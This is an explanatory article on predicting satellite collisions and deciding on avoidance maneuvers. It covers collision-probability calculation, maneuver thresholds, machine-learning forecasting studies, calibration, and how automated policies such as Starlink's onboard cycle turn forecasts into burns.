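# Predicting Satellite Collisions and Acting on the Prediction: What Must Be Shown Before a System Maneuvers on Its Own

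## From collision warning to maneuver: who predicts, who decides and who acts

Satellite collision avoidance means predicting when two objects in orbit will pass dangerously close and moving one of them if the danger seems real enough. The European Space Agency's *CREAM* (2025), a page on an automation project, lists more than 11,000 active satellites around the Earth and over 1.2 million pieces of debris larger than a centimeter. Objects in orbit usually meet at more than 10 kilometers per second, so a collision will most often end the mission of any working satellite involved, and the fragments threaten everything else near that altitude. The first collision between two whole satellites was in 2009, between a working Iridium communications satellite and a dead Russian Cosmos satellite. Stardust-R's *Advanced Machine Learning and Computational Techniques for Space Traffic Management*, an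 introductory course page, puts the number of fragments large enough to track at over 2,000.

Operators call a predicted close approach a conjunction, and the time of closest approach is when the two objects are predicted to be nearest each other. Most conjunctions require no action, so most of the work consists of deciding not to move the satellite. According to ESA's *Automating collision avoidance* (2019), a typical satellite in low orbit received hundreds of alerts a week, about two of which took an analyst hours to assess, and ESA moved each satellite a little more than once a year.

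### From tracking to the warning message

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a research satellite orbits about 600 kilometers up, and its orbit crosses that of a fragment of an old rocket stage. Radars and telescopes of the US Space Surveillance Network observe both objects from time to time. Software fits an orbit to each object's observations and stores it in a catalog, which covers objects larger than about 10 centimeters in low orbit. Each fitted orbit is an estimate, so it comes with a covariance matrix, which describes the uncertainty in the object's estimated position and velocity. The position uncertainty can be pictured as an ellipsoid around the predicted point, and the ellipsoid grows the further ahead the prediction runs.

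In its handbook of best practices for collision avoidance, NASA (2026) advises against using the public "two-line elements", the compact orbit summaries that most people take for the catalog. They are too inaccurate, and the model behind them yields no usable covariance. A second, more precise catalog exists for collision avoidance. An operator can't simply order more observations of the fragment, because most of the sensors serve other missions and military needs come first.

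A satellite's operator knows where it plans to steer the satellite, which radar cannot measure. Operators share this information as an ephemeris, a table of the satellite's predicted positions over time that may include planned maneuvers. For satellites in low orbit, NASA asks for an ephemeris covering seven days, with a covariance at every point, and for three updates a day if the orbit dips below 500 kilometers. Orbit predictions based on tracking assume no burn, so without the ephemeris they would miss any conjunction that a planned burn would create.

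The 19th Space Defense Squadron of the US Space Force then screens for conjunctions by moving an ellipsoidal volume along the satellite's predicted path and listing every object that enters it. The volume extends well beyond the distance at which the objects could touch, so the list is deliberately long. If our fragment is on it, the squadron's software calculates the time of closest approach and issues a conjunction data message (CDM), the standard report of a conjunction, which gives both objects' predicted states and uncertainties. Screening runs every eight hours, and an ephemeris that just misses one run may take up to 16 hours to get through. There were about 600,000 messages a day in 2023, three times the 2020 rate, according to *Collision avoidance*, a page of the German Aerospace Center (DLR).

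The squadron's task ends once it sends the message. The satellite's owner, or a specialist acting for the owner, then judges the risk. For NASA's uncrewed spacecraft, that specialist is a program called Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis (CARA). The operator still decides whether to perform a burn and carries it out.

### The collision probability

Most operators base their judgment on the collision probability (Pc), the estimated chance that the two objects will hit each other, computed from their predicted states, covariances and sizes. The usual method dates back to the Space Shuttle program and a 1992 publication, and NASA's *Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024) describes it step by step.

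A collision depends only on the objects' relative position, so the analyst first subtracts one predicted position from the other. The result is the miss vector, and its length is the miss distance. The analyst then adds the two covariances and assigns the combined covariance to one object, treating the other's position as exact. The analyst also encloses each object in a sphere. The sum of the two radii is the hard-body radius, and the calculation counts a collision if the centers come closer together than that.

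Then comes the step that makes the problem easy. The encounter is over so quickly that both paths are practically straight lines, and the combined sphere sweeps out a straight tube along the direction of the relative velocity. Where along the tube the other object sits makes no difference to whether the two collide. That removes one dimension. On the plane perpendicular to the relative velocity, called the conjunction plane, the tube appears as a disc and the combined uncertainty as an elliptical hill of probability. Pc is the share of the hill that stands on the disc:

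Pc = 1 / (2π √(det C)) · ∬_A exp(−½ rᵀ C⁻¹ r) dx dy

Here C is the combined covariance projected onto the plane, a two-by-two matrix, and r is a point in the plane measured from the center of the hill. A is the disc, which has the hard-body radius and is centered one miss distance from the center of the hill.

When the disc is small beside the hill, the hill's height hardly changes across it and the integral shrinks to something one can do by hand:

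Pc ≈ R² / (2 σx σy) · exp(−½ (x²/σx² + y²/σy²))

R is the combined hard-body radius, σx and σy are the standard deviations along the two axes of the ellipse, and x and y are the components of the miss distance along those axes. If the satellite and the fragment have a combined hard-body radius of 10 meters, the standard deviations are 500 and 100 meters, and the predicted miss is 500 meters along the long axis and 100 along the short one, Pc is about 3.7 in 10,000. If new tracking doubles both components of the miss but the uncertainty stays the same, Pc drops to about 1.8 in 100,000, a twentieth of its earlier value. A correction of about half a kilometer, to the predicted position of an object moving several kilometers every second, is therefore enough to turn an alarming conjunction into one of little concern.

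The method rests on four assumptions. First, the errors in the two positions are independent, which can fail when both objects fly through the same badly forecast atmosphere. Second, the paths are straight and the covariances constant during the encounter. Third, the position errors are Gaussian and the velocity errors negligible. Fourth, the encounter is a single isolated event, so the formula does not suit two satellites that drift alongside each other and build up risk the whole time. NASA considers these assumptions good for most conjunctions in low orbit. For the rest it has slower methods. The most demanding, Monte Carlo simulation, draws many possible trajectories at random and counts the collisions.

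Organizations can calculate different Pc values even for a well-behaved encounter. The US military's messages often report the integral over the square that encloses the disc, because it can be solved exactly without numerical integration. For a small disc, this raises the result by about 27 percent because the square's area is that much larger. The input data differ too. Newman (2025), in *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment*, tells operators to expect different values from NASA and the Defense Department for the same close approach, and says neither is wrong.

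### The threshold and the decision

Operators of satellites in low orbit customarily consider moving them when Pc exceeds 1 in 10,000. NASA recommends this value and reports broad agreement on it. In *Risk reduction and collision risk thresholds for missions operated at ESA*, Merz, Bastida Virgili and Braun call it a "quasi-standard" and presume that many operators apply it without asking where it came from. ESA instead picks a threshold that should cut a satellite's collision risk by about 90 percent, then checks how many burns a year that threshold will require.

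In one of their examples, the effect of a threshold depends on the age of the orbit data. The operator moves a large satellite in polar orbit at about 600 kilometers when the collision probability reaches 1 in 10,000. If the last orbit update is half a day old at closest approach, this removes more than 98 percent of the risk and takes 1.7 maneuvers a year. With an update two days old, it removes 95 percent and takes 3 maneuvers a year. Other operators choose very different thresholds; SpaceX moves its Starlink satellites at 3 in 10 million.

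Even when Pc crosses the threshold, the decision to maneuver also depends on the geometry of the encounter and the quality of the other object's orbit estimate. For this reason, *Automating Maneuvers* (Newman and Hejduk, 2024) warns that Pc alone is often insufficient. Under NASA's handbook, analysts should in most conditions treat the data as unfit to act on if they had to extrapolate the fragment's orbit over a longer span than the observations cover. A burn based on such data might make the encounter more dangerous.

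In low orbit, the first CDM arrives at most seven days before closest approach because air drag makes longer predictions unreliable. In *NASA Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis (CARA) Compendium for Artificial Intelligence*, Mashiku, Newman and Highsmith place the critical decisions between a couple of days and several hours before closest approach. Operators receive fewer than seven CDMs on average for a high-risk event, so they have little data for judging a trend. Some conjunctions are detected less than eight hours ahead, typically after a solar storm has changed the drag. ESA's operations center decides about one day ahead whether to start preparing commands, and often makes a final go or no-go decision after that.

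The maneuver commitment point is the latest time at which an operator can decide to maneuver and still have time to do it. Waiting until then can be useful because new tracking usually shrinks the uncertainty and most risks disappear. But a late burn has to be larger than an early one to reduce the risk by the same amount. NASA admits that it has no clear rule for choosing between an early and a late maneuver, and that the choice often depends on matters such as who is available to staff the later one.

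### The burn and the second screening

Suppose the data are good and the fragment's Pc is still 3.7 in 10,000 at the commitment point. The operator designs a burn, and NASA suggests aiming for a Pc of about 3.2 in a million or lower, which is roughly 30 times below the threshold. Larger reductions bring diminishing returns over a satellite's lifetime.

A maneuver puts the satellite on a path that passes different objects, so before the burn the operator submits an ephemeris that includes it for a special screening against the full catalog. The plan passes if the collision probability of the original conjunction falls as far as intended and that of every other conjunction stays at or below 1 in 10,000. The operator sends the commands to the satellite only after the plan passes. If the thruster misfires, the operator should send out a corrected ephemeris at once, because other operators will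 already be planning around a path that the satellite is not on.

Avoiding a fragment is simpler than avoiding a working satellite, whose operator has probably received the same warning and may also be preparing a burn. Two maneuvers that each make sense alone can together leave the satellites at greater risk of collision than if neither had moved. NASA advises the operators to agree which satellite will move and to keep the other on its published trajectory until after closest approach.

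### Grades of automation

Software can take over any part of this chain, and how much it takes over is a matter of degree.

| Grade | What the system does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Reports the conjunction and its estimated risk | Judges the risk, designs any maneuver and commands it |
| Recommend | Advises whether to move | Decides, then designs and commands the maneuver |
| Prepare a maneuver | Designs a specific burn, ready to send | Approves or rejects that burn |
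| Execute unless vetoed | Schedules the burn and carries it out | Can stop it in time |
| Execute alone | Chooses the burn and carries it out | Sets the rules beforehand |

In a 2021 case study, ESA described a process near the top of the table, in which software handled most of the data while a debris analyst monitored it, alerted the flight control team to high risks and helped design the maneuvers. ESA's CREAM system goes further and prepares avoidance maneuvers for the ground team to implement. As of August 2025 it ran on the ground, and demonstrations in orbit were still in preparation. The satellites at the bottom of the table plan a maneuver on board and often execute it shortly afterwards without anyone on the ground knowing. Newman and Hejduk call this irresponsible if nobody has screened the maneuver first. Large constellations are the main reason for this kind of automation because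 they have to maneuver so often. Starlink reported over 200,000 avoidance burns in six months.

Independent execution means carrying out a maneuver without a person approving that particular maneuver. The last two grades both qualify, since a person's silence does not count as approval. The definition applies wherever the computer is, so a ground computer that sends a burn command with nobody watching is executing independently. Newman and Hejduk point out that the satellites of a modern constellation may be in near-continuous contact with the ground, which makes the distinction between "on board" and "on the ground" much less meaningful. They look instead at whether a human reviews individual actions and whether the calculation uses information from outside the constellation.

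NASA wants every automated system to be able to pause or abort a planned maneuver on command from the ground. But some constellations have no continuous link, and if a satellite is out of contact from when it plans a burn until it fires its thrusters, the operator cannot veto the maneuver. Such a system belongs in the last row of the table, even if its manual classifies it differently.

### The forecaster and the policy

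Whether a system uses machine learning has little to do with whether it acts by itself. The forecaster is the part that estimates collision risk, by physics-based calculation or by machine learning, and it may well have no access to the thrusters. Mashiku and colleagues tested several machine learning methods on about 450,000 CDMs from 2015 to 2018 to see whether the methods could help people decide sooner or with more certainty. They concluded that the methods needed significant further work before anyone could consider them for operations. *Update on ESA's Space Safety Programme and its Cornerstone on Collision Avoidance* describes a team that trained a neural network on about 15,000 past events to predict how the uncertainty in a conjunction would evolve, in response to a call for tools to support human operators.

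In the reverse case, a system acts on its own without any machine learning. *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (Oktenli, 2026) describes a pipeline that receives a CDM, calculates Pc, compares it with a threshold and generates a maneuver plan. If the pipeline also sends the plan to the satellite, the system carries out the maneuver on its own, using a formula from 1992. Oktenli objects that this arrangement treats a measurement as a mandate to act, often because of a configuration setting that somebody chose months or years earlier. He argues that whether an encounter warrants action and whether a machine may take that action are separate decisions. He does not want a person to approve every small correction, which he thinks could itself be dangerous in a large fleet.

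The policy is the rule that turns forecasts and other information into an action, which may be to wait, ask for more data, maneuver in a given way or hand over to an operator. Suppose two policies use the same forecaster. One fires the thrusters the first time Pc passes 1 in 10,000. The other waits for the commitment point, checks that the data are fit to use and has the new trajectory screened. If both receive the same messages, any score for forecast accuracy will be the same for both. But the first policy will burn fuel on conjunctions whose risk would have fallen without a maneuver, and it may eventually steer the satellite into the path of another object because it doesn't screen the new trajectory.

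Anyone asked to approve independent execution needs to know things about the policy that a forecast score does not measure. These are usually set out in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use under stated conditions. For a collision avoidance system, the stated use might be as narrow as small burns by one type of satellite to avoid debris. The evidence would have to cover what the policy does when a warning is wrong, when the data are old and when the other operator cannot be reached.

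## How well collision risk can be forecast, and what an accuracy score leaves out

An operator who must commit to a maneuver a day or two before closest approach would like to know what collision probability (Pc) the last conjunction data message will show. For most conjunctions, Pc falls as new tracking data arrives, so an early burn often turns out to have been unnecessary, but for a few it rises. Much of the machine learning research on satellite collisions has tried to learn from past conjunctions whether Pc will rise or fall, which would let operators decide sooner and save fuel.

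### ESA's forecasting competition

In October 2019 ESA opened a public competition to see whether anyone could forecast collision risk. *Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge* (Uriot, Abay and colleagues, 2020) describes the data, which consisted of 199,082 messages about 15,321 close approaches, an average of 13 messages each. ESA had collected them between 2015 and 2019 while supporting its own satellites and those of its customers. Over two months, 96 teams submitted 862 entries.

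For the events that counted toward the score, the teams saw only messages from at least two days before closest approach. They had to predict the Pc calculated from the event's last message, which came less than a day before. The two-day limit matters because, according to *Conjunction Data Messages for Space Collision Avoidance behave as a Poisson Process* (2023), operators have to decide roughly one to two days ahead and can only be sure of having a message from before that window.

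An event counted as high risk if its final Pc was at least 1 in a million, a hundredth of the customary maneuver threshold of 1 in 10,000. ESA chose the lower cutoff to get more examples, since 515 events in the database met it and only 30 met the customary threshold. Of those 515, only 216 had messages at the right times, and ESA put 150 of them into the test set along with 2,017 low-risk events.

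The score had two parts. Teams worked with the base-10 logarithm of Pc, so that 1 in 10,000 becomes −4 and an error of 1 means being wrong by a factor of ten. The score was

L = MSE / F2

where MSE is the average squared error of the predicted logarithm, taken over the high-risk events only. F2 measures how well the forecast separates high risk from low:

F2 = 5pq / (4p + q)

Here p is precision, the share of flagged events that were high risk, and q is recall, the share of high-risk events that the forecaster flagged. F2 runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to recall than to precision, because missing a dangerous event is much worse than a false alarm. A lower L is better.

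The organizers also scored a forecast that involves no learning and just repeats the latest collision probability, and only 12 teams did better.

| Forecast | L (lower is better) | Squared error on high-risk events | F2 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest Pc repeated | 0.694 | 0.513 | 0.739 |
| First place (sesc) | 0.556 | 0.407 | 0.733 |
| Second place (dietmarw) | 0.571 | 0.437 | 0.765 |

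The winning team cut the squared error in the logarithm of risk by about a fifth, which reduced the typical error on a high-risk event from a factor of about 5.2 to about 4.3. But the winner was slightly worse than the repeated-value baseline at telling high-risk events from low-risk ones, which is what an operator would mostly want from the forecast.

The winning team's method makes the result look weaker still. The team began with random forests and automated machine learning pipelines, which did very well on the training data but scored between 0.83 and 1.0 on the test set, worse than repeating the latest Pc. It then switched to a short list of hand-set thresholds. If the latest Pc was slightly below 1 in a million, one rule raised the forecast above that level. If the predicted miss distance was over 30 kilometers, another rule lowered the forecast to just below it. The team then adjusted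 some values by hand, and was among the teams that admitted probing the test set by trial and error to find the high-risk events.

On the training data, the same thresholds scored 1.077, worse than the 0.804 for the repeated value. Much of the winning margin therefore probably came from the makeup of the test set, in which high-risk events were more than twice as common as in the training data.

The third-placed team did use a neural network, one designed to learn from few examples by comparing events with each other. The team needed this design because it wanted the network to recognize events that looked safe two days before closest approach but ended as high risk, and it had only 23 examples to train on.

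Repeating the latest value is the best possible forecast for a random walk, a series whose next step has nothing to do with its previous ones. Pc isn't exactly a random walk, but 65 percent of the surveyed teams also found it enough to use the latest message or a few summary statistics, ignoring the order of the messages. *Predicting the Probability of Collision of a Satellite with Space Debris* (Catulo, Soares and Guimarães, 2023) followed up on this finding by applying hidden Markov models to ESA's data. In these models, the next value depends only on the current state of the system, not on how it got there. If conjunctions do behave like this, giving a network a longer memory would improve its forecasts little.

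*Towards Automated Satellite Conjunction Management with Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) introduced recurrent neural networks, which read an event's messages in order and retain information from earlier ones. The networks were Bayesian, so that their predictions would include a measure of uncertainty. This work led to an open-source tool called Kessler. *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026) describes Kessler as helping operators decide where to look, and notes that such tools do not replace human oversight.

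### NASA's review of its own studies

NASA's conjunction program had a larger archive, of about 450,000 messages, and tried more methods. Mashiku and colleagues added several thousand simulated encounters for some tests. High-risk cases were so scarce that the researchers lowered the collision probability (Pc) at which a case counted as high risk.

| Method | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | Sort cases into safe and unsafe, using one parameter at a time | 77% matched the reference labels when the parameter was Pc |
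| Support vector machine | The same | 99.95% matched when the parameter was Pc |
| Fuzzy inference (graded if-then rules) | Combine several parameters into one decision | Many combinations gave outputs that made no intuitive sense |
| Deep neural networks | Classify 1,000 simulated encounters | Several parameters together did better than Pc alone; adding layers did not reliably help |
| Shallow neural network | Flag events with Pc above 1 in 100 million | 94.4% accurate, with no such event missed |
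| Long short-term memory network | Predict the miss distance | Average error 211 m, maximum 2,480 m |

The shallow network's perfect detection is less impressive than it sounds because the threshold is one ten-thousandth of the one at which operators usually maneuver. The review calls the improvement over ordinary Pc thresholds extremely marginal.

The last method in the table, a recurrent network, is the most interesting because it was used to make a real forecast. It kept a running memory of an event's messages and predicted, an average of 1.8 days ahead, how far apart the two objects would be at closest approach. NASA trained it on events with predicted misses of less than 5 kilometers. It was accurate to about 200 meters when the predicted miss distance had stayed fairly steady from one message to the next. The errors were larger when that distance had fluctuated, which is when an analyst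 would most want help.

Whether 211 meters is a good result depends on the direction of the miss, which a miss distance does not include. The satellite and rocket fragment from the earlier example have a combined radius of 10 meters, standard deviations of 500 and 100 meters, and a predicted miss of about 510 meters. If the miss lies entirely along the long axis of the uncertainty ellipse, Pc is about 6 in 10,000. If it lies along the short axis, Pc is about 2 in a billion. The first case calls for a maneuver and the second can be ignored, even though the miss distance is the same. Even if a network predicted miss distance with no error, the operator would still need the geometry and the covariance.

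Mashiku and colleagues conclude that fully automated machine learning decisions are not currently viable for operational risk assessment. One reason is a shortage of data. Most events with a miss distance under 5 kilometers had fewer than four messages, and each more sophisticated model had fewer usable events than the one before.

Another reason is that conjunctions evolve erratically. Simulated cases that started from the same encounter often developed in completely different ways. The next Pc also depends on when a sensor next observes the fragment, what it measures, whether either satellite makes a routine maneuver in the meantime, and whether there is a solar storm. None of this can be predicted from the earlier messages.

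Another objection in the review is that a neural network gives operators little insight into why it produced a particular answer. People who may have to justify risking an expensive spacecraft or interrupting its mission want to see the reasons.

Some of these objections may weaken over time. The archive ends in 2018 and the networks are old designs, so the tests don't show how much a newer network could learn from the same messages. More data will accumulate, and methods for explaining a model's output may improve. But even a better network won't have information that the messages never contained, such as the timing and results of future observations. An operator could reduce this problem by ordering more tracking where sensors are available.

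For now, NASA sees more promise in using learned models to pick out the conjunctions that deserve an analyst's attention. *Space AI* (2025), a review of artificial intelligence in space, similarly describes these models as most useful for sorting alerts and reducing false urgency.

### Accuracy, recall and false alarms

NASA's recurrent network had 782 events to learn from, of which 27 were high risk. A forecaster that labeled every event safe would be right about 755 of them, an accuracy of 96.5 percent, but it would miss all 27 high-risk events. When one outcome is rare, a problem called class imbalance, accuracy mostly measures how well a forecaster does on the common one.

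The forecaster's recall is zero because it catches none of the 27 dangerous events. But a forecaster that labels everything dangerous has a recall of 100 percent, so recall needs to be read alongside the false-alarm rate, the share of safe events flagged as dangerous.

*Early Prediction of Satellite Collision Probability Using a Hybrid TCN-Transformer Model* (Tok, Yağlıoğlu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that predicts the Pc in the next message. It was trained on real messages received by the Turkish space institute TÜBİTAK UZAY. One part of the network picks up short-term changes between messages. The other is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, which weighs all the messages in an event against each other. Like ESA, Tok and colleagues called an event risky if its Pc was 1 in a million or higher.

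The model's reported accuracy was 94 percent on 133 test events. Labeling every event safe would have given 88 percent. The model caught 13 of the 16 risky events and missed 3, a recall of 81 percent. It raised 5 false alarms among the 117 safe events, a rate of 4.3 percent.

The recall is a rough estimate because there were so few risky events. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 57 to 93 percent, so the true recall might be only slightly above half. Tok and colleagues also don't report how well the latest Pc would have done as the forecast. After ESA's competition, that is the most useful comparison to have, and without it we can't tell how much the network adds.

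Whether a forecast counts as accurate also depends on the choice of threshold. In one test event, the model predicted a Pc of about 2 in 100,000, and the next message gave 1.23 in 10,000. Both values are above the study's threshold of 1 in a million, so the event counts as a success. An operator who maneuvers at 1 in 10,000 would count it as a miss, because the actual value was above that threshold and the forecast was well below it. Tok and colleagues say the forecast remains in the same risk regime, which is true at their threshold but not at 1 in 10,000, the threshold most operators use.

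When dangerous events are rare, even a forecaster with a low false-alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. In ESA's database, 30 of 15,321 events ended with a collision probability of 1 in 10,000 or above. Suppose a forecaster matched the Turkish model's two rates on these events, catching 81 percent of the dangerous ones and flagging 4.3 percent of the others. It would catch about 24 of the 30 and raise some 650 false alarms, or about 27 for each dangerous event it caught. Because precision depends on how common dangerous events are, it will be higher on a test set enriched with high-risk events than in daily operations.

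Lowering the threshold usually catches more dangerous events but also produces more false alarms. The best threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error, which neither recall nor the false-alarm rate measures.

### Calibration without collisions

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain on each of 100 days, it rains on about 30 of them. Recall does not measure calibration, because a forecaster could rank every conjunction in the right order, catch all the risky ones and still report a Pc ten times too high for each.

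Calibration matters because operators compare Pc with a fixed threshold. In the rocket-fragment example, halving both standard deviations lowers Pc from 3.7 in 10,000 to about 0.7 in 10,000, with no change in the predicted positions. An operator who would have maneuvered now does not. That is the right decision if the smaller uncertainties are realistic, but if they are too small, the satellite is in more danger than its operator thinks.

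Checking Pc by counting collisions requires a very large number of conjunctions. With a stated value of 1 in 10,000, it would take about 10,000 conjunctions to expect a single collision, and far more to tell whether the stated value was off by a factor of two. ESA found 30 events at or above that level in its database. Even if each had a Pc of 1 in 1,000, the expected number of collisions would be only 0.03, so seeing none would tell us almost nothing about whether the stated values were accurate.

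Operators also lose the most informative cases, because they rightly move the satellite when Pc gets high enough, and nobody learns whether it would have collided. For ESA's competition, the organizers deleted all messages from before a maneuver, because those messages cannot predict a Pc that the maneuver later changed. This was sensible, but it removed some of the most dangerous conjunctions from the training data.

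ESA's teams predicted a later collision probability (Pc) instead of whether a collision would occur, and the Turkish model does the same. These models therefore learn to predict what the conventional calculation will produce once it has better data. If that calculation has a persistent error, such as a covariance that is always too small, a model will learn to reproduce the error and will score well for doing so.

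NASA used Monte Carlo simulation to label some of its cases as safe or unsafe. Given only Pc, the support vector machine agreed with 99.95 percent of those labels. This is less remarkable because the Pc formula and the simulation both calculate collision probability from the predicted positions and covariances. The agreement shows that the formula is a good shortcut, but it doesn't test whether the positions and covariances were right.

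In a simulation, the correct answer is known, so a system's decisions can be checked against it. Cozzolino (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Risk Assessment and Maneuver Decision-Making for Satellite Conjunctions*, generated encounters whose exact geometry he knew, then added errors to imitate real messages. He trained five networks to decide whether a maneuver was necessary, each on a dataset with a different error. However, real tracking errors may not follow the rules he chose for the simulated ones.

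Real data allow a partial test of the stated uncertainties. *AUTOCA Autonomous Collision Avoidance System*, by Stroe, Stanculescu and colleagues, describes software that compares an object's earlier predicted positions with the one in the newest message. It expresses each difference in units of the stated uncertainty, a measure called the Mahalanobis distance. If the uncertainties are realistic and the errors Gaussian, the squares of these distances follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Their average should be 3, and about one in twenty should exceed 7.8. If the stated standard deviations are only half as large as they should be, the average will be about 12.

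The software then looks for a scaling factor that would make the observed distances fit the curve, and applies it to the covariance before recalculating Pc. This requires at least three earlier independent updates. With fewer, the software uses a preset range of factors, which will often happen with high-risk conjunctions because they have so few messages.

Comparing earlier predictions with the newest message is the most useful check available, since it can reveal covariances that are too small long before anything collides. But it relies on the newest message being correct, and that message is also an estimate. If the same bad assumption about the atmosphere affects every message, the predicted positions may agree closely and all be wrong.

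### What a perfect forecast would leave open

A forecaster that always predicted the exact collision probability (Pc) in the last message, two days ahead, would have scored zero in ESA's competition, the best possible result, with perfect recall and no false alarms. Operators could use it to skip the burns they now perform for risks that are about to disappear, and to start preparing earlier for risks that will persist.

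For a conjunction heading toward a collision probability (Pc) of 2 in 10,000, operators would learn only that number from the forecast. The objects would have a 9,998 in 10,000 chance of missing each other. With that forecast, operators would still have to decide whether the risk justifies using fuel and interrupting the mission.

The accuracy score also doesn't measure how well a system chooses a maneuver. Each past event in the test data shows how Pc changed while the satellite stayed on its planned path. It doesn't show how a burn of a given size and direction would have changed Pc, or what else the satellite would then have passed close to. Once the satellite fires its thrusters, the forecast for its planned path no longer applies.

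The score also leaves out timing. Tok and colleagues give their model the same credit for predicting the next message correctly whether closest approach is five days away or five hours. A satellite with chemical thrusters might manage a burn at short notice, but electric thrusters produce so little thrust that an avoidance maneuver takes much longer. The same correct forecast can therefore come in time for one satellite and too late for another.

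The consequences of an error also depend on who or what receives the forecast. If the forecast goes to an analyst, a false alarm may waste an hour of work, and the analyst may notice that the orbit data are poor. If it goes straight to a system that can fire the thrusters, the same false alarm can cause a needless burn. F2 uses one fixed weighting for missed events and false alarms, so the forecaster would get the same score in both cases.

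Some researchers have begun to optimize the maneuver decision itself. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (2025) presents a method meant to minimize the fuel a satellite uses and tests it on historical messages. Judging such a system requires knowing how much risk remains after it acts. Historical messages can show this only where the satellite actually did what the system would have chosen.

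## How a policy turns a forecast into a maneuver

A policy can fail even when the forecaster reports the right collision probability (Pc). It might use propellant on a conjunction that needed no action, wait until it is too late for a burn to help, burn in a direction that doesn't reduce the risk, or move the satellite into the path of another object.

The policy also needs information that a forecast doesn't contain, so the same Pc may justify different actions for two satellites. Mediasat's *Starlink satellites dodged collisions over 207,000 times in six months* (2026), which summarizes Oktenli's essay, lists the age of the data, whether the other object can maneuver, whether a crewed spacecraft is nearby, the time left to coordinate and the remaining fuel.

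### The threshold rule and what it leaves open

The simplest policy compares Pc with a fixed number and maneuvers if Pc is higher. Anyone can check such a rule, a small onboard computer can run it, and an operator can estimate from past conjunctions how many burns a year it will require. But "maneuver above 1 in 10,000" doesn't specify when to make the comparison or which burn to perform, so two operators can publish the same threshold and run quite different policies.

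Timing matters because of how avoidance burns work. Most of them push the satellite along its direction of flight. A push forward raises the orbit slightly, so each lap takes a little longer and the satellite falls further behind its original schedule with every lap. Over several orbits the shift is roughly

shift ≈ 3 × Δv × t

where Δv is the change in speed and t is the time between the burn and closest approach. A shift of 1 kilometer takes a speed change of about 4 millimeters per second a day ahead, and about 31 millimeters per second three hours ahead. The late burn therefore uses eight times as much propellant.

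An early burn uses less propellant but is more likely to be unnecessary. Nathan Benz, who managed an experiment with NASA's four small Starling satellites, says in a NASA article that his team occasionally performs a maneuver it would have found unnecessary had it waited.

The direction of the shift can matter more than its size. In the earlier example of the research satellite and the rocket fragment, Pc was 3.7 in 10,000, and the uncertainty was five times as large along the long axis of the ellipse as along the short one. Three burns that each change the predicted miss by 300 meters might use the same amount of propellant but have different effects on Pc. If the burn widens the miss along the short axis, Pc falls to about 2 in 10 million. If it widens the miss along the long axis, Pc falls only to 1.7 in 10,000, which is still above the usual threshold. If it narrows the miss along the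 long axis, Pc rises to 5.6 in 10,000.

A burn can also interrupt the satellite's work, and a satellite that has to stay in an assigned slot needs another burn to get back. A fixed threshold accounts for these drawbacks only when someone chooses the number, so a satellite with nearly empty tanks maneuvers at the same threshold as one with full tanks. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, thinks operators maneuver too often. He told Pultarova (2026), in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, that satellites are "frequently dodging ghosts" because nobody can predict air drag well enough to tell real threats from false ones.

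### Two policies with the same forecasts

Suppose ten conjunctions each have a Pc of 2 in 10,000 three days before closest approach. By the last day, new tracking data has lowered eight of these probabilities to 1 in a million and raised the other two to 1 in 1,000. A calibrated forecaster could produce these numbers, because the expected number of collisions across all ten is about 0.002 at both times.

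Under one policy, the satellite burns as soon as the collision probability (Pc) passes 1 in 10,000, and nobody screens the new trajectory. Under the other, it waits until the last day and makes no burn that would create a new conjunction. Burns under either policy reduce Pc to 1 in a million. Suppose also that one of the ten unscreened burns puts the satellite on a path with a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a third object, and the operator doesn't notice.

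| Policy | Burns | Risk left in the ten conjunctions | Risk from new conjunctions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never move | 0 | 2,008 | 0 | 2,008 |
| Burn at once, unscreened | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Wait and screen | 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait and screen, but the thrusters need two days | 0 | 2,008 | 0 | 2,008 |

Risks are given in millionths of an expected collision. Both policies received the same messages from the same forecaster, but burning at once left about a hundred times as much risk as waiting. Nearly all of that risk came from the one bad burn. With screening, the early policy would have been as safe as waiting but would still have used five times as many burns.

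The ranking reverses in the last row, where the satellite's electric thrusters need two days for an avoidance maneuver. The waiting policy identifies the two dangerous conjunctions too late to avoid them, so burning at once is safer despite the bad burn. How safe each policy is therefore depends on the satellite, and evidence gathered on one type may not apply to another.

### Starlink's decision cycle

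SpaceX's Starlink is by far the largest constellation that maneuvers automatically. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, describes how Starlink's policy worked in 2023. Four of its authors were at SpaceX, so the description is close to first-hand.

When the constellation began, a satellite had no quick way to get a new trajectory screened, because the 19th Space Defense Squadron runs its screening only every eight hours. SpaceX worked around this by using a large screening volume, so that the conjunction data messages (CDMs) cover the cataloged objects near the satellite's path, including ones that are harmless now but could become dangerous after a burn. With these messages on board, the satellite can check a burn that nobody on the ground has screened.

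About every ten minutes, the onboard software goes through the following steps:

1. It recalculates the satellite's position and predicts its path for the next 48 hours.
2. It checks whether the path stays inside the satellite's assigned slot, or close to a preset trajectory if the satellite is climbing or descending, and plans a burn if it doesn't.
3. It compares the resulting path with the objects in the uploaded CDMs.
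4. If it finds a high-risk conjunction, it changes the path and checks again, until it finds one that meets the safety standard.
5. It sends the new plan to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity.

The software can add or change ordinary burns, which only keep the satellite where it should be, until 12 hours before the burn, or 3 hours for a satellite that is climbing or descending. After that, the plan is locked, and only the collision avoidance part of the software can change it. A satellite in its slot typically burns within about five hours of finalizing a plan.

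The ten-minute interval applies only to the estimate of the satellite's own position. The estimate of the other object's orbit improves only when new CDMs arrive, so the software may recalculate 48 times between two screening runs with the same error in that orbit.

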